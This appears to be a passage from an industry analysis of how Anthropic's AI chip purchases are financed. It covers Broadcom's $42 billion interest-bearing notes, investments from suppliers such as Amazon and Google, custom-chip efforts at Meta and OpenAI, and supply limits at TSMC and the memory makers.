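Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's payments for chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the contract:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter.
2. Instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later.
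3. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach.
4. Every quarter, the interest becomes part of the debt, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash at the time.

If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% interest. Anthropic can't draw the loan as cash, so it can't spend it on another company's chips. The published contract omits the price of each pod of chips, so outsiders can't calculate what Anthropic pays for TPU computing even if they know the interest rate.

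Outside lenders finance other TPUs through a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the debt at about $35 billion and reports that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying and the used chips were worth less than the debt, Broadcom could have to cover much of the loss. Forkast mentions a $36 billion follow-on deal and gives a total of $71 billion, which probably includes both deals.

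This credit is an advantage of buying TPUs that doesn't show up in chip prices. If Anthropic designs its own chip, it will need a partner or lender to finance the hardware, and lenders may charge more for a chip with only one possible user, because a TPU is easier to lease to somebody else.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Several of Anthropic's suppliers finance the company that buys from them:

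| Company | What it supplies | Financing for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium capacity | $13 billion invested by April 2026, and up to $20 billion more |
| Google | TPU capacity | Up to $20–30 billion more |
| Broadcom | TPU systems | Up to $42 billion in notes |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | Up to $5 billion |
| Nvidia | GPUs | Up to $10 billion |

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the Microsoft and Nvidia figures and dates them to November 2025. Anthropic also committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud that month. For Google, Rijo gives $30 billion and Forlini gives $20 billion, which may be what remained after Google had paid part of the $30 billion. Google can make its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity.

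When a supplier invests in a customer, its own money may pay for some of what the customer buys from it. Amazon's $33 billion investment in Anthropic equals 30% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS, and Google's $30 billion investment equals 25% of the commitment to Google. Even if Anthropic spent all of this money on the investors' own clouds, it would need other funds for most of what it has committed to spend. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the demand is mostly real. But the investments make the contracts weaker evidence that Anthropic would have chosen the same chips from a seller that hadn't invested in it.

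The investments can also affect profits much more than the chips do. Amazon's net income for the second quarter included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. That is more than eight times the chip business's quarterly revenue and more than three times AWS's operating income. Such gains can reverse quickly. Alphabet, another shareholder in Anthropic, lost $8.66 billion on all its equity investments in the third quarter, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

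Anthropic has limited its partners' influence as shareholders through a class of non-voting shares, most of which belong to "strategic business partners". These partners still control much of Anthropic's hardware supply.

### Meta, OpenAI and continued GPU purchases

Neither Meta nor OpenAI sells its chips, so their revenue doesn't measure the chips' value. Meta's 44% cost reduction applies only to recommendation models it moved to MTIA 2i. Nobody outside the company can convert the percentage into dollars without knowing how much Meta spends on those models.

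CRN reports Broadcom's claim that Jalapeño costs half as much as a GPU. OpenAI has reported no saving, and it couldn't have measured one in normal service before deploying the chip. Broadcom shipped the first Jalapeño chips in the quarter that ended on 2 August, months before OpenAI planned to serve customers with them.

OpenAI and Meta still buy many of their chips from other companies. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and in February 2026 Meta announced a deal for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. These plans can change, and they don't show how many chips have arrived. According to Amazon, OpenAI has also committed to multiple gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, whom 黃 cites, says that OpenAI has placed new orders for TPUs as well. OpenAI therefore expects to run its models on competitors'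 chips even though it has a fast chip of its own.

Amazon is further along but also still buys GPUs. It deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to early 2026, and more than half were Trainium, so up to about a million could have come from other companies. Because a Trainium2 chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best, Trainium's share of the computing was probably smaller than its share of the chips. By autumn, Amazon was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year.

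Nvidia's GPUs still run most AI workloads, according to SiliconANGLE. Demand has grown so quickly that companies with custom chips have kept buying GPUs.

### What Broadcom earns

Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That was 56% of the company's sales. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, custom accelerators made up 73% of the AI revenue, which is about $12.2 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89 billion in one quarter, about seven times Broadcom's revenue from custom accelerators.

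In September Broadcom (2026) forecast total revenue of $34.8 billion for the following quarter. It expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* lists some of the demand behind these forecasts: 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027, another 10 gigawatts in 2028, and more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in the 2028 financial year.

Anthropic's 15 gigawatts over two years would be far more than the 3.5 gigawatts that InterCapital attributes to the April agreement. Anthropic may have ordered more since then, or Broadcom may be counting business it expects but hasn't signed. If the forecasts are right that Broadcom will supply 15 gigawatts to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2028 and earn $230 billion from all its AI customers, those two would pay it at most about $15 billion per gigawatt on average. That price would cover chips and networking,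 but not buildings or electricity.

Broadcom CEO Hock Tan says his company is shipping Google's TPU 8i inference chip ahead of MediaTek's training chip, the 8t, although work on the 8t began earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom had the 8t and MediaTek the 8i, but Tan is better placed to know which chip his company makes. If the comparison is fair, an experienced partner can save months, which helps explain why chip owners accept that partner's margin.

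Kuo expects MediaTek to be the only design supplier for TPUs after the ninth generation, which is hard to reconcile with Broadcom's long-term agreement to develop future TPUs. Google could keep Broadcom for a smaller part of the work, or Kuo could be wrong.

### The foundry and the memory makers

Amazon does much of its own chip design, but it can't get as many chips as it wants. Peter DeSantis, who oversees the programme, told Bloomberg that the main challenge in selling Trainium will be getting enough supply from TSMC. Jassy said the companies that design advanced chips share one manufacturer and "everybody gets an allocation". Each Trainium chip that Amazon sells to other companies therefore leaves AWS with one fewer to rent to its own customers.

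Memory is another constraint. In its July results, Amazon named memory chips among the supply problems that could change its forecasts. Higher memory prices raise the cost of both custom chips and GPUs.

Broadcom says it has secured the supply it needs for its 2027 forecast. A small customer might therefore get chips sooner through Broadcom than by approaching a foundry and memory makers itself. Anthropic would give up that advantage if it managed the foundry itself, as it plans to. Broadcom would also have mixed interests as a design partner, because each of Anthropic's own chips could replace a TPU that Broadcom already expects to sell.
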